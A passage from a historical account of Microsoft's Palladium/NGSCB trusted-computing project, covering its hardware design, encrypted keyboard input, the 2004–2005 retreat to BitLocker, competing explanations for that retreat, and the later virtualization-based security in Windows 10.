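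| USB, keyboard and mouse | Encrypted input | Keeps other programs from reading or faking what the user types |

### Walls around memory

Processors already had a kernel mode and a user mode. England and colleagues added a second division, between a normal mode, which ran Windows and its programs, and a trusted mode, where the nexus had its own kernel mode.

The memory controller had to enforce the exclusion vector, the list that Peinado and colleagues used to keep devices out of protected pages. The patent *Mechanism for selectively blocking peripheral device accesses to system memory* describes a controller that checks where each request came from before deciding whether to allow it. With one bit for each 4-kilobyte page, the list takes up only 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes, on a PC with 512 megabytes of memory.

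Intel called its version of these changes LaGrande. Paul Otellini, the company's president, announced it in September 2002. In October 2003, Gates expected the next generation of processors to support NGSCB fully. Intel shipped LaGrande as Trusted Execution Technology in 2007, after Vista had gone on sale. AMD released its counterpart in 2006 as part of its Secure Virtual Machine technology. Neither was on the market in April 2005, when Microsoft postponed most of NGSCB.

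### A new security chip

The security chip was much further along. In July 2002 Atmel (2002) announced that its chip was shipping in some of IBM's T30 notebooks, making it the first chip built to the industry alliance's specification to reach a production PC. A year later Infineon and National Semiconductor were also selling such chips.

All of these were version 1.1, which would not work for NGSCB. Biddle wrote in August 2002 that it lacked some of the basic operations Palladium needed. One difficulty was that a version 1.1 chip cleared its measurement registers only when the PC restarted, but the nexus might start days after Windows. Version 1.2 added registers that the processor could reset when it launched protected software. The Trusted Computing Group released the first 1.2 specification in 2003.

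Microsoft wanted the chip to provide at least RSA for signatures, the AES cipher for sealing, and SHA-1 for measurements. England and colleagues also mention a random number generator and counters that can only go up. The counters are useful because sealing a file does not stop anyone from copying it. If an agent kept electronic cash in a sealed file, its owner could spend the money and then restore an older copy. An agent that stored the counter's value in the file would detect that the copy was out of date.

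The chip also had to be fixed to the machine. Microsoft ruled out a plug-in version because the chip was meant to authenticate a particular PC, and a portable one could authenticate any PC it was plugged into.

### Following one keystroke

When someone types the letter "k" in a chat program on an ordinary PC, the keyboard sends a code for the letter to a driver, which puts it in a buffer, and Windows passes it to the program. The program then draws the letter in the *frame buffer*, the memory that holds the picture on the screen. EFF describes one type of spyware, called a keylogger, that records what the user types and another, called a screen-grabber, that records what the screen shows.

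Two patents explain how the protected version might have worked. Avraham, Chew and colleagues (2008), in *Providing secure input to a system with a high-assurance execution environment*, a Microsoft patent filed in October 2003, cover the route through the software. The other patent, *Secure communication with a keyboard or related device*, covers the encryption. Together with the rest of the design, they suggest this sequence:

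1. The user clicks on the chat agent's window. Windows knows this window only as a "shadow", a stand-in that marks its position. The click switches the nexus into a mode in which it keeps the user's input.
2. The user presses "k". The keyboard encrypts the keystroke and sends it over the USB cable.
3. Windows receives the encrypted keystroke, which it can't read, and passes it to the nexus.
4. The nexus decrypts it, works out which agent it is for, and delivers it.
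5. The agent adds the letter to the message in its protected memory.
6. The graphics hardware displays the letter in a region of the screen that Windows can't read.

The encryption has to hide patterns as well as letters. If every "k" produced the same code, a spy program could work out the letters by counting how often each code appeared. The keyboard therefore uses a cipher called triple-DES with *chaining*, which mixes each block of data with the previous encrypted block so that the same letter comes out differently each time. The keyboard and the receiving software also begin by exchanging fresh numbers, as in attestation, to prevent a virus from replaying recorded keystrokes.

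In this design even ordinary typing takes a detour. If the user is writing in a Windows program, the nexus is in its standard mode, and it decrypts each keystroke and hands it back to Windows. This fits awkwardly with Microsoft's assurance that the nexus would never impose itself on programs that had not asked for its services, although those programs would receive the same letters as before. (The patent also gives the example of a nexus that runs only "certain certified applications", which is not what Microsoft was telling the public in 2003.)

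Taking away any one of the parts would give a spy program somewhere to read the "k":

| Missing part | Where the letter would leak |
|---|---|
| Keyboard encryption | The buffer where the Windows driver collects keystrokes |
| Trusted mode in the processor | The agent's memory, which the Windows kernel could read |
| The check on devices | The agent's memory, which a network card could copy |
| Protected graphics | The frame buffer |
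| Security chip | An altered nexus that had obtained the keyboard's key |

The last row assumes that the nexus would keep its copy of the keyboard's key in sealed storage, the obvious place for it. Without the chip, nothing would tie the key to the genuine nexus.

Even with all five parts, a virus could draw a window that looked just like the chat agent's. If the user clicked on it, the nexus would stay in standard mode and Windows would receive the message. At Microsoft's May 2003 hardware conference, WinHEC, Biddle said that protected windows had to look noticeably different from ordinary ones. The graphics chip maker Nvidia was the first company to announce support for this.

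The secure path drew the same suspicion as the other features. Adam Back predicted video cards whose memory the owner could not read, and perhaps encrypted signals to the monitor and speakers, all to protect films and music. Biddle answered that he did not want anyone "snooping my passwords from the keyboard buffer" or reading his account details from the frame buffer. Both uses are plausible, because if spyware can't read the frame buffer, neither can the owner's recording software.

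### Prototypes and prices

Several companies brought keyboard hardware to the 2003 conference. Atmel and Microsoft showed a prototype USB keyboard, and Fujitsu gave a demonstration with Comodo, a security company. The keyboard in Microsoft's own demonstration contained an encryption chip from SafeNet, the SafeXcel-810 (SafeNet, 2003). Most of the other components did not exist yet, so Microsoft had to imitate them in software.

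In the interview Microsoft published during the conference, Willman said processor makers had made a great deal of progress. Two months later, England and colleagues described the processors, chipsets, and video and input hardware as "in different stages of development". They expected "many" machines to offer a limited form of secure input and output, so some might have gone without it. Comodo's *SIDEN Trust Chip Brochure*, however, lists a protected way to type as one of four mandatory requirements for NGSCB.

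Progress on the secure path was slow after that. In April 2005, Microsoft was still working on secure input and output, including graphics, according to BetaNews' *Longhorn to Feature Next-Gen Security* (2005).

Public statements about cost were vague. England and colleagues required hardware changes that would not add much to the cost of producing a PC. Willman, addressing the manufacturers, said that faster and cheaper machines were getting harder to tell apart and that NGSCB would let them "charge a premium". Together, these statements made NGSCB attractive to PC makers, provided customers would pay extra for it. Manny Novoa, a security architect at HP, said in eWeek's *Microsoft to Get More Control of the PC?* that manufacturers would probably sell machines both with and without NGSCB at first, and let buyers decide whether it was worth the money.

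Novoa expected "a good couple of years" to pass before these machines reached a critical mass. Microsoft said at the conference that it did not expect wide adoption in the year of release, and that support for servers would come later.

### Who would go first

A keyboard that encrypts its keystrokes is of little use on a PC with no nexus to decrypt them, and a processor's trusted mode is wasted if no software uses it. Writing an agent means splitting a program in two, and a software company has little reason to do that work until enough customers own the machines. Each company would have preferred to wait for the others. eWeek quotes a blunt summary of the software problem: if nobody writes programs that take advantage of the hardware changes, "Im done".

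The need to have all five parts ready for Longhorn made the project harder. If each part had, say, an independent 80% chance of being ready, the chance of all five being ready would be only about 33%. A delay in any one could delay the whole feature or leave a gap that a spy program could use.

Microsoft tried to get everyone to start at about the same time. It scheduled 16 hours of sessions on NGSCB at the 2003 conference, where Gates acknowledged that "many pieces" had to come together. Biddle planned for developers to start on new programs that autumn, and for test versions and the first machines to follow in 2004. He expected the first customers to be companies with valuable secrets, such as drug formulas. They were a sensible first market because a large company can buy thousands of identical PCs and commission software for them without waiting for the general public. Such orders would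 still have fallen far short of the 100 million machines that Poole had thought necessary.

Microsoft often dropped big architectural changes as a release date approached, but Bekker (2003), in *Palladium on Display at WinHEC*, took this plan seriously. Bekker noted that announcements at the conference tended to be reliable because hardware makers had to start designing from what they heard there. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft were more doubtful. In *Secure PC Effort Continues* (2003), they warned that manufacturers might balk at making a new chipset and changing their processors and peripherals when customer demand was so uncertain. They also thought NGSCB would probably miss Longhorn, then due in late 2005.

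Willman had told the manufacturers that anyone who had not started within a year would probably be "behind the curve". A year later, Microsoft was redesigning NGSCB and could not yet give details, although Evers (2004) reported in *WinHEC* that the plan still called for changes to the processor, chipset and graphics card. Cherry (2004) advised partners and customers in *NGSCB* to wait. A company that had followed Willman's advice might by then have spent a year building to a specification that was about to change.

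Some parts could avoid this problem because they were useful on their own. IBM could sell notebooks with a version 1.1 security chip in 2002 because the chip protected keys without a nexus. Comodo designed its keyboard chip to work also as a smart-card reader, a USB key fob or a keyboard with a USB hub, so that it could make more chips and lower the cost. The trusted mode and the protected graphics had no separate use like this in 2003. IT World Canada reported in 2005 that what remained of NGSCB was support for the TPM and a secure startup feature, and IBM and HP were already selling PCs with the chip.

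### Second thoughts about the keyboard

At the 2004 conference Microsoft announced a major revision of secure input, citing cost, the hardware it required and problems with usability.

Every protected keyboard and mouse needed its own encryption hardware, and keyboards are so cheap that even a small extra cost matters. Customers would also have had to replace keyboards that still worked.

Judging from the patent by Avraham and colleagues, the usability problem may have been that users could lose track of which mode the nexus was in. The user had to put it into the right mode by pressing a special combination of keys or clicking on an agent's window. There were several ways back to standard mode, including any action that left no agent's window on the screen. A user who lost track could type a password into Windows, and the encryption would not have helped, because the nexus would have decrypted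 the password and passed it to Windows as designed.

### Attacks on the hardware itself

NGSCB was designed to defend against software attacks. Microsoft stated in its FAQ that it did not protect against hardware attacks by someone in control of the machine. England and colleagues explained that protection against tampering costs money and that most attacks on users came from malicious software or were carried out remotely. They expected some companies and governments to buy machines that were more resistant to tampering. Biddle had called extensive tamper resistance "a waste of time" for most systems. He also admitted that hardware could always give Palladium false information, so the system moved the problem of trust from software to hardware without removing it.

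This exclusion kept the parts cheap, and it was reasonable for a banking customer, who has no wish to attack their own PC. It was a more serious weakness when the person holding the machine was the adversary, such as a laptop thief or someone trying to copy a rented film. Police with a seized machine could also be in that position. Microsoft planned no mandatory system for giving them keys, but said they could conceivably break the chip.

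Microsoft offered reassurance that breaking one chip would expose only one machine, not allow a "break once, break everywhere" attack, because each chip had its own keys. But England and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who broke a chip would also get its attestation key, and could then impersonate a legitimate machine to any service. A key posted on the internet could be noticed and revoked, but if the attacker kept it private, detecting the break might require physically inspecting the hardware.

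The damage could also spread through the data. A compromised machine could release everything that other people had sent to it, and since every customer received the same film, one such machine was enough to leak it. England and colleagues told distributors to assume that some customers would have compromised machines and could copy and redistribute what they received.

The difficulty of such an attack was still a matter of judgement two years later. Schoen (2005) reported Microsoft's view that attacking the chip would take inexpensive equipment but considerable skill and time. That would probably deter a casual laptop thief. Schoen thought that corporate spies or law enforcement agencies might well automate the attack, and that the protection would look less adequate if such tools became cheap and easy to get.

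## How the plan shrank between 2003 and 2005

Microsoft dropped the name Palladium on 24 January 2003, well before it cut any features. A spokesperson said the new name described the effort better and signalled a new phase, according to IT World Canada's *Microsoft drops 'Palladium' code name*. The company also faced a possible legal fight with a small firm over the name Palladium. Neowin's *What's in a name?*, which reproduces a CNET News.com report, quotes Mario Juarez, the product manager, as saying that Microsoft had long intended to change the name. Juarez admitted that the "misunderstanding" around Palladium was also a factor, but denied that the company was trying to dodge criticism.

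Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, thought the name's bad connotations were the more likely reason, although many of them were undeserved. He predicted in Princeton CITP's *Microsoft De-Names Palladium* that everyone outside Microsoft would pronounce NGSCB "pal-AY-dee-um".

### Demonstrations and a preview

In spring 2003 Brandon Baker, a Microsoft security engineer, told IT World Canada that the company would soon demonstrate NGSCB on "real hardware as opposed to emulators", which are programs that imitate hardware. The prototype Microsoft showed at the hardware conference in May used both real hardware and emulators, according to a report on the Information Security News mailing list.

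Neowin's *NGSCB demo at Windows Hardware Engineering Conference* describes two of the demonstrations. In one, a program copied text out of Notepad but failed to copy it out of a protected program. In the other, the presenters altered a protected program's file on a second PC, and the program on the first PC then could not open it. These demonstrations illustrated isolation and tamper detection well, but they used small programs, so they showed little about how hard it would be to protect a large existing one.

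Microsoft's representatives gave different accounts that week of how NGSCB would reach customers. Gates said Longhorn would include part of it, and Mike Nash, who ran the security unit, wanted NGSCB-ready PCs to go on sale with Longhorn, as CRN's *Gates Unveils Next Generation Secure Computing Base* reported. But Biddle said NGSCB would come out as separate software and pieces would move into Longhorn over time.

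Developers got their first code at a conference in Los Angeles in October 2003. The preview let them write agents in an emulated environment, without the new hardware. Juarez called it "very early stuff" and told IT World Canada that programs written with it might not work with the finished version 1.

Microsoft also narrowed its plans for version 1 to specific business applications, with no consumer software. In May, Biddle had expected only that companies would be the first buyers. Microsoft was working with customers in finance, healthcare and government on programs for signing documents, viewing secure data, and sending secure messages and e-mail.

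In November Nash showed NGSCB, running on a prototype of Intel's LaGrande hardware, resisting several software attacks. Microsoft still scheduled it for Longhorn, according to the press release *Company Unveils Rights Management Services, Outlines Investments To Further Protect Windows* (2003). The same press release announced a separate product, Rights Management Services, which let people decide who could open, print or forward the documents and e-mails they wrote. Levy had listed e-mail that nobody could forward among the uses of Palladium, and Microsoft was now selling that feature without requiring special hardware. The protection was weaker because software alone could defeat it, as Schoen later pointed out.

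### "Canned" or "alive and kicking"

On 5 May 2004, during the next hardware conference, CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that Microsoft executives had confirmed that NGSCB would be "canned". Citing Juarez, CRN said this was because customers and software makers did not want to rewrite their programs. It also reported that Microsoft was moving quickly to support a different protection called No Execute, or NX.

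NX defends against *buffer overruns*, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside room for, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. If the excess data contains code, the attacker may be able to make the processor run it. With NX, Windows can mark pages of memory as holding only data, and the processor won't run anything in them. Existing programs could benefit without being rewritten, and Windows could turn NX off for a program that didn't work with it.

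NX could not replace the partition, because it does not hide a banking password from the Windows kernel or let a bank check which program is running. Juarez told CRN that there was "no tie" between the two, although NX reflected hardware progress that Microsoft had not foreseen. The company would also continue to support LaGrande.

Microsoft denied the report the same day. Juarez told Foley (2004), in *Microsoft: 'Palladium' Is Still Alive and Kicking*, that "NGSCB is alive and kicking," and the plan was still to deliver version 1 with Longhorn. Juarez also told Naraine (2004), in *Microsoft: Full Steam Ahead for Palladium*, that the company was doing "the exact opposite" of killing the project.

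CRN and Microsoft agreed about most of the facts. In the CRN article's direct quotations, Juarez says that Microsoft was still deciding how to fit NGSCB into Longhorn and would have "a complete story" later in the year. He does not mention cancellation. When he denied the report, he confirmed that Microsoft was reworking the design because customers objected to rewriting their programs. "We initially required a lot of application rewrite," he told Fisher (2004), in *Microsoft Modifying Palladium*. A large British bank was interested but worried about the changes required. An American manufacturer liked the idea of reliably identifying the computers of remote employees and partners, but wanted this to work out of the box.

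Juarez also admitted to Foley that the NGSCB team had not worked out how agents would fit in with *managed code*, which used a new set of programming interfaces and was how Microsoft was urging developers to write Longhorn programs. Microsoft left NGSCB out of the Longhorn build it gave to conference attendees because, Juarez said, they were mostly driver developers and the wrong audience for it. But Juarez also had to correct an earlier statement about whether version 1 would include tools for writing agents, because Microsoft had not decided.

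### What the redesign was meant to change

Juarez told Evers that Microsoft now wanted to protect more than the small amounts of data that agents could handle, and to give existing programs at least part of the benefit.

Tech Monitor reported that Longhorn would take over scheduling, startup and advanced drivers, which would simplify the nexus, although the 2003 design had already left scheduling to Windows. The nexus might also support the Windows programming interface, the functions that ordinary Windows programs call. That would have removed one of the main obstacles to moving a program into the partition. The research firm Gartner expected the change to make NGSCB useful for disk encryption and network security, among other things.

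This major change would have been hard to reconcile with the original aim of keeping the nexus small, because supporting more of the Windows interface would have meant either putting more code in the partition or relying more on Windows outside it. Microsoft did not explain how it would solve this. Juarez said that much of the design had "not yet been solidified" and that it was unclear which parts would appear first.

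"Shelved" was therefore a fair description of the 2003 design, though not of the whole project, which continued. Microsoft had stopped updating its preview, and developers could no longer count on the programming model they had learned seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB* repeated the stronger claim that Microsoft had dropped the project, but also quoted a Trusted Computing Group spokeswoman who said Microsoft would keep its seat on the board.

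CRN's report proved more reliable than Microsoft's denial on the point that mattered most to customers, because Longhorn shipped without a nexus. Even the promise to include version 1 had been modest, since Microsoft officials had already said, according to Foley, that the technology would not affect customers until version 2, which had no release date.

### A late Windows and a missing update

Longhorn was also running late. Newsweek had expected the next major Windows release around 2004. By spring 2003 the release date was 2005, and a year later it was 2006, although many people in the industry expected 2007. Microsoft delayed the first test version from the second half of 2004 to the first half of 2005, according to Computerworld.

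On 27 August 2004 Microsoft committed to releasing Longhorn in 2006 and cut features to meet that date. The main feature cut was WinFS, a new storage system that Gates had wanted for years. Jim Allchin, who ran the Windows group, said that Microsoft had to "make some trade-offs" to deliver what customers wanted in a reasonable time. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft: Longhorn Coming in 2006* (2004) points out that the announcement did not mention NGSCB. It also says that Windows XP Service Pack 2, a large update released that month, had taken up most of Microsoft's development resources for desktop Windows for nine months.

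Other parts of Longhorn had also seemed likely to create a lot of work for developers. Taft (2004), in *Microsoft to Gut Longhorn to Make 2006 Delivery Date*, thought the cuts might please those who had expected to rewrite their programs for Longhorn.

Microsoft had promised details of the new NGSCB by the end of 2004 but had not released them when the year ended. IT World Canada reported that the silence added to speculation that the project was dead. Microsoft also gave NGSCB less time at its annual hardware conference, a rough sign of the project's decline. It scheduled 16 hours of NGSCB sessions in 2003 and four sessions in 2004, one of which it cancelled. The preliminary agenda for April 2005 listed two, including "How to build NGSCB-enabled systems", but the final agenda listed none.

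Microsoft replaced that session with one on building support for Secure Startup. This feature, which would check a PC's startup code and encrypt its disk, was the part of NGSCB that Longhorn would include. Greg Sullivan, a product manager for Windows, called it "the first manifestation of the grand NGSCB plan" and confirmed that Longhorn would not deliver the rest. In *Microsoft reveals hardware security plans*, Lemos (2005) called the feature a much smaller subset of what Microsoft had intended. Selena Wilson, a marketing director in the security unit, preferred to call the change "an evolution of that original vision".

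Most of the 2004 redesign was missing too. The redesign would have put large elements, such as the operating system and its administration, in separate secure compartments instead of protecting individual programs, according to a vnunet article by Tom Sanders reproduced in Slavakion's forum post *Longhorn's Palladium is cut down to Secure Startup* (2005). Allchin told Sanders that not all of this technology would be available and that "the main thing is Secure Startup". Manny Novoa of HP called the result "NGSCB with a delay" and expected the rest in 2007 or 2008.

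Microsoft gave no date. According to BetaNews, Allchin had said earlier in April that the next phase, code-named Unity, would use virtualization to isolate parts of the operating system. But *Microsoft: 'Trusted Windows' still coming, trust us* (2005) reports that Wilson offered no road map when a reporter asked how Microsoft would get from Secure Startup to the broader plan.

### How Secure Startup worked

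Microsoft released Secure Startup as BitLocker in the Enterprise and Ultimate editions of Windows Vista. Its main purpose was to protect the data on a lost or stolen laptop. A Windows password alone does not protect the data, because a thief can start the laptop with another operating system, or move its disk to another PC, and read the files.

At the 2005 conference, Microsoft program manager Stacy Stonich played a thief with two stolen laptops. On the unprotected one, a hacking tool found 33,000 files, including a document about the coming bankruptcy of the fictional company that owned the laptop. On the one with Secure Startup, the tool found only meaningless characters, according to IT World Canada's *Startup gets locked down*.

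BitLocker encrypts the whole Windows volume, the part of the disk that holds Windows and the user's files, and seals a key to it with the security chip. Ourghanlian (2006), in *L'Implémentation des Spécifications du TCG au sein de la plateforme Windows*, gives the startup sequence for a PC with a conventional BIOS. In slightly simplified form:

1. When the PC starts, the chip resets its measurement registers to zero. A small piece of the firmware runs first, which only a process approved by the manufacturer can change.
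2. This piece measures the next part of the firmware, records the result in the chip and only then runs it. The firmware later measures the first code on the disk in the same way.
3. That code measures the next stage, and so on until the Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows.
4. The boot manager asks the chip to unseal the *volume master key*. The chip compares its registers with the values they had when BitLocker sealed the key.
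5. If they match, the chip releases the key. The boot manager then puts a random value in one of the registers, so a program that runs later can't obtain the key by asking again.
6. The master key decrypts a second key, which Windows uses to decrypt data as it reads them from the disk and encrypt data as it writes them.

If a virus has replaced one of these stages, the stage before it will already have recorded the change. The virus also can't erase the record, because software cannot set a register to a value of its choice. It can only *extend* the register, which makes the chip hash the old value together with a new measurement:

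New value = SHA-1 (old value, new measurement)

A toy version multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the remainder after division by 101. If three startup components measure 12, 40 and 7, the register goes from 0 to 12, then 76, then 33. If a virus changes the second component so that it measures 41, the register ends at 36 and the chip withholds the key. With numbers this small, an attacker could easily find another measurement that returns the register to 33, but this is not practical with SHA-1.

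A mismatch puts the PC into recovery mode. The user then has to type a long numerical password or insert a USB drive containing a recovery key, which BitLocker created during setup. A company can keep copies of its employees' recovery passwords in its central directory. Microsoft's *BitLocker Drive Encryption Technical Overview* warns that without the password or the key, the data may be lost for good.

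Secure Startup let Linux start as usual, but Linux would have different measurements from Windows, so the chip would not give it the key to the Windows volume. The rest of NGSCB also withheld secrets from unfamiliar software instead of preventing it from running. Allchin described the feature misleadingly in 2005 when he said that the hardware would not "let you boot that software", meaning another operating system. Slavakion, who reposted the vnunet article, similarly wondered whether inserting a Linux CD would lock the hard disk.

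### Updates, PINs and thieves

BitLocker measured the startup code from the moment the PC was switched on, whereas NGSCB would have measured only the nexus. BitLocker therefore had the update problem that Kühn and colleagues described. Before updating the BIOS, an administrator had to disable BitLocker temporarily, which left an unencrypted key on the disk. Afterwards BitLocker erased this key and sealed the master key again, but a thief who took the laptop before then could have read everything on it.

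This method was also more practical because it needed only a version 1.2 security chip and a BIOS that could take the measurements, not the trusted processor mode, protected graphics or encrypted keyboards. HP planned to sell a business desktop with such a chip later in 2005. Microsoft did not require the chip for its "Ready PC" logo, which told buyers that a computer could run Longhorn, so some buyers would get a PC that could not check its startup code. BitLocker could still encrypt the disk on such a machine if the user inserted a USB drive with a key at every start.

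The chip could release the key without the user doing anything, which was convenient but gave the least protection. A thief who switched on the laptop would get as far as the ordinary Windows login. Microsoft recommended adding a PIN or a USB key for sensitive data.

### What was left of the four features

Once Windows was running, BitLocker did nothing to stop a virus from reading the user's files, because Windows decrypted them for any program allowed to open them. The four features had been meant to protect data in exactly this situation:

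| Feature | Plan in 2003 | Secure Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Strong process isolation | Windows cannot read an agent's memory | Absent |
| Sealed storage | Each agent can seal data for itself | The chip seals a key to the whole Windows volume |
| Secure path | Other programs cannot read what the user types or sees in an agent | Absent |
| Attestation | A remote service can check the nexus and the agent | Absent |

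Only sealed storage survived, in a reduced form, as part of BitLocker in Windows Vista. BitLocker protected a banking password stored on the disk if someone stole the PC while it was switched off. It did not stop a virus that infected Windows after startup from copying the password from a program's memory or recording it as the user typed.

BitLocker met the main demand customers had made in 2004. It automatically protected any program installed on the encrypted volume, without anyone having to rewrite the program. But it would not have satisfied the American manufacturer that wanted to authenticate remote employees and partners, because it did not prove anything to another computer.

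Critics welcomed the loss of attestation. Schoen reported from the 2005 conference that publishers and online services would not get a hardware-based way to force people to use particular programs. He did not consider BitLocker similar to DRM, because authorised users could still back up their data or move it to other software. He still worried that Microsoft could build on this "innocuous" feature in later versions of Windows to help programs restrict their users, and he again asked for an owner override.

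## Which reasons explain the retreat

Microsoft retreated twice, perhaps for different reasons. In May 2004 it gave up the 2003 design and started another, and by April 2005 it had postponed most of the new one. An explanation also has to cover the years after Vista, because Windows 7 came out in 2009 without a nexus.

People at the time blamed the work of rewriting programs, missing hardware, weak demand, the pressure to finish Longhorn, and public hostility. BitLocker's survival doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations, because it is consistent with all five. BitLocker needed no rewritten programs, ran on a chip already on sale, was small enough to finish, and gave critics little to object to.

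### The work of rewriting programs

Microsoft's own explanation in 2004 was that customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs. "We set a pretty high bar for entry," Juarez told Fisher. Evers, Naraine and eWeek all reported the same reason that week, but they were all quoting Juarez, so their reports do not independently confirm it.

Juarez also had a motive for preferring this explanation. Microsoft was denying a report that it had cancelled the project, and presenting the redesign as a favour to customers who liked the product supported that denial. A product manager was unlikely to volunteer that few people wanted the product or that the critics had done damage.

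There is better evidence than Juarez's word, though. Cram's guide had told developers to divide their programs months before Microsoft had to explain the retreat. Martin Reynolds of Gartner also blamed the original design, according to Internet News' *Gartner Hails 'Palladium' Modification*. Reynolds wrote that the team had isolated the project from the rest of Windows development, which was why programs needed major rewrites. Gartner sells advice to technology companies and their customers, so it was not entirely disinterested, but it had much less at stake than Microsoft.

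The rewriting burden explains the first retreat well but the second less well, because Microsoft had started the redesign to remove that burden. Gartner expected Longhorn to launch with NGSCB components that would identify users without passwords. When most of the redesign was missing too, Microsoft gave CNET the same reason as before. Wilson said the company had decided to "give customers something that is easy to implement now and upgrade over time". The redesign may have failed to remove the burden, but Wilson did not say so.

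### Missing hardware and weak demand

Analysts at Directions on Microsoft doubted in June 2003 that customers would want NGSCB. Cherry (2004), in *Appendix A, Next-Generation Secure Computing Base*, repeated the doubt in March 2004, two months before the redesign, saying that demand was uncertain particularly because NGSCB required hardware that was not yet available and agents that could use it. Both warnings deserve some weight because the analysts gave them before the retreat. Their firm sold advice to Microsoft's customers and had no product of its own to defend, though analysts usually risk little by telling customers to wait.

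Cherry's explanation implies that weak demand was partly a result of the other problems. The British bank and the American manufacturer that Juarez described wanted the protection but not the work. Suppose a bank has 30 programs that handle secrets and 20,000 PCs. If rewriting each program costs $200,000 and replacing each PC early costs $800, the bank would pay $6 million for the programs and $16 million for the PCs. The bank might be very interested in NGSCB at no extra cost but not at $22 million.

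CNET also attributed the 2005 cuts to "practical worries" about cost and hardware, which it said had forced Microsoft to change its plans again. It named no source, but the dates support the claim, because the new processor features arrived only in 2006 and 2007. When companies could first get Vista, in November 2006, few of their PCs could have run even a finished nexus.

Microsoft was partly to blame for the hardware delay, since chip makers had little reason to hurry while it was changing the design. The company had also announced the project very early. In 2004 remarks that Tom's Hardware reprinted from CRN, Juarez admitted that the project had been "very, very far off in the future" when Microsoft announced it.

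A lack of suitable hardware seems the best explanation for the second retreat, but this explanation is weaker after 2007. When Windows 7 came out, Intel and AMD had been selling suitable processors for at least two years. Encrypted keyboards were still unavailable, but Microsoft had been revising that part of the design since 2004.

### The Longhorn deadline

Microsoft committed to a 2006 release in late August 2004. In September, its officials revealed that they had scaled NGSCB back from the original design, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *How Much Will Longhorn Matter* (2004). The timing suggests that the deadline influenced the decision. Redmond Channel Partner also reported that Allchin called the removal of WinFS a trade-off and said customers cared more about other things, including enhanced security and easier deployment. NGSCB would have improved security but made deployment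 harder.

Microsoft did not publicly give the deadline as its reason for cutting NGSCB. Sullivan came closest, telling IT World Canada that Microsoft had invested in ambitious visions before and ended up with products "different than we thought", but that remark makes the outcome sound normal without explaining it.

The deadline can't explain the May 2004 redesign, which came three months before Microsoft committed to that date, although Longhorn was already late by then. The deadline does help explain why the unfinished redesign didn't ship in Vista. But it doesn't explain why Microsoft released nothing similar until 2015, because the company could have finished the work after Vista shipped.

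### Public hostility

Biddle reportedly gave a different answer in a July 2008 blog post, naming negative perception as the biggest reason that work on NGSCB stopped. He was unusually well placed to know, since he had led the project from the beginning, and he had left Microsoft in 2007, so he no longer had to follow a company line. But as the project's founder, he may also have found it easier to believe that the public misunderstood it than that the design was too demanding for its users.

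Nobody doubts that the hostility existed. Hinde's 2004 Purdue University thesis, *Trusted Computing*, describes "angry protests from many quarters". CNET's June 2008 retrospective, *Whatever happened to Microsoft's DRM plan?*, opens with the "unrelenting criticism" that Microsoft weathered. CNET had reported on the controversy for years, and controversy interests readers more than a chip maker's schedule does. In any case, Microsoft could have weathered the criticism and then dropped Palladium for another reason.

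The timing counts against Biddle's explanation. Much of the criticism came in 2002 and 2003, when Microsoft was still pressing ahead. It demonstrated NGSCB in May 2003 and gave code to developers that October. Microsoft thought the reaction had become less negative after it explained the design at technical conferences in 2003, and CNET reported in 2005 that some concerns had eased. The retreat began about seven months after developers could first try writing agents.

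Cutting features did not end the suspicion either. In August 2005, Schneier's *Trusted Computing Best Practices* accused the Trusted Computing Group's board of delaying its software guidance so that it would not apply to Vista. He had no direct evidence and called for investigative reporting.

The best evidence for Biddle's view is that Vista left out attestation, the feature critics disliked most. The security chip that BitLocker used could already sign its measurements, and the American manufacturer wanted a reliable way to identify remote computers. Microsoft therefore had some of the hardware and at least one interested customer, and it may have left attestation out to avoid another fight. Attestation also faced a technical obstacle. Without a nexus to measure, it would have covered either the startup code alone or all of Windows and its drivers, and few services could have kept a list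 of every acceptable combination of drivers.

Some of the opposition came from inside Microsoft, where people argued over the early name "Trusted Windows" because it implied that ordinary Windows could not be trusted. This may be related to the isolation Reynolds described, though Reynolds did not say so.

Roger Kay, an analyst at IDC, told Tom's Hardware that DRM had been Microsoft's main aim and its "ticket to Hollywood". If so, Microsoft might have lost interest once music and film companies were willing to sell their work for PCs with weaker protection. But this explanation doesn't fit the plans for version 1, which was for businesses that wanted to sign documents and send secure messages.

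### The partition that came back in Windows 10

Windows 10, released in 2015, included a partition much like the one Microsoft had given up. Microsoft calls it *virtualization-based security*. A hypervisor starts before the Windows kernel and uses the processor's virtualization features to divide the machine's memory between Windows and a small secure kernel. The hypervisor controls the tables that determine which memory each side can reach, so a virus that has taken over the Windows kernel still can't read the secure side.

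One of its main uses is Credential Guard, which protects sign-ins on company networks. After an employee types a password, Windows keeps secrets derived from it so that the employee doesn't have to type it again for every server. Attackers who took over one PC used to copy these secrets out of memory and use them to get into other machines. With Credential Guard, signing in to a file server by one common method works roughly like this:

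1. A program asks Windows to connect to the server, just as it did before.
2. The server sends a random challenge, and the Windows sign-in service passes it to a counterpart in the partition.
3. The counterpart uses the secret to calculate the right answer and returns only the answer.
4. Windows sends the answer to the server, which accepts the connection.

Cram recommended the same division in 2003, but this time Microsoft divided its own sign-in service, and the programs that used it got the protection without being divided themselves. But a few older sign-in methods need the secret itself and stopped working, so companies that relied on them had to make changes.

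Microsoft also didn't have to persuade the industry to build new parts. Processor makers had added virtualization features largely so that one server could run several operating systems, and by 2015 most business PCs had those features. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2005 that the company would build on NGSCB in its work on virtualization. That work led to Hyper-V, the hypervisor that Windows 10 uses for the partition.

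Credential Guard protects less than NGSCB would have. It has no secure path from the keyboard, so a keylogger can still record the password as the employee types it. An attacker who controls Windows can't copy the secret, but may be able to use it through the partition while the employee is signed in.

Microsoft turned Credential Guard on by default in 2022 for suitable business PCs running Windows 11, and later did the same in Windows Server 2025. Windows 11 still includes virtualization-based security in 2026. Other companies can now also run part of a program in the partition, in what Microsoft calls a *VBS enclave*, though in 2025 Microsoft limited enclaves on Windows 11 to version 24H2 and later. Developers must still divide a program to use an enclave, which is much the same job they faced in 2003, but Credential Guard protects sign-ins whether or not they do it.

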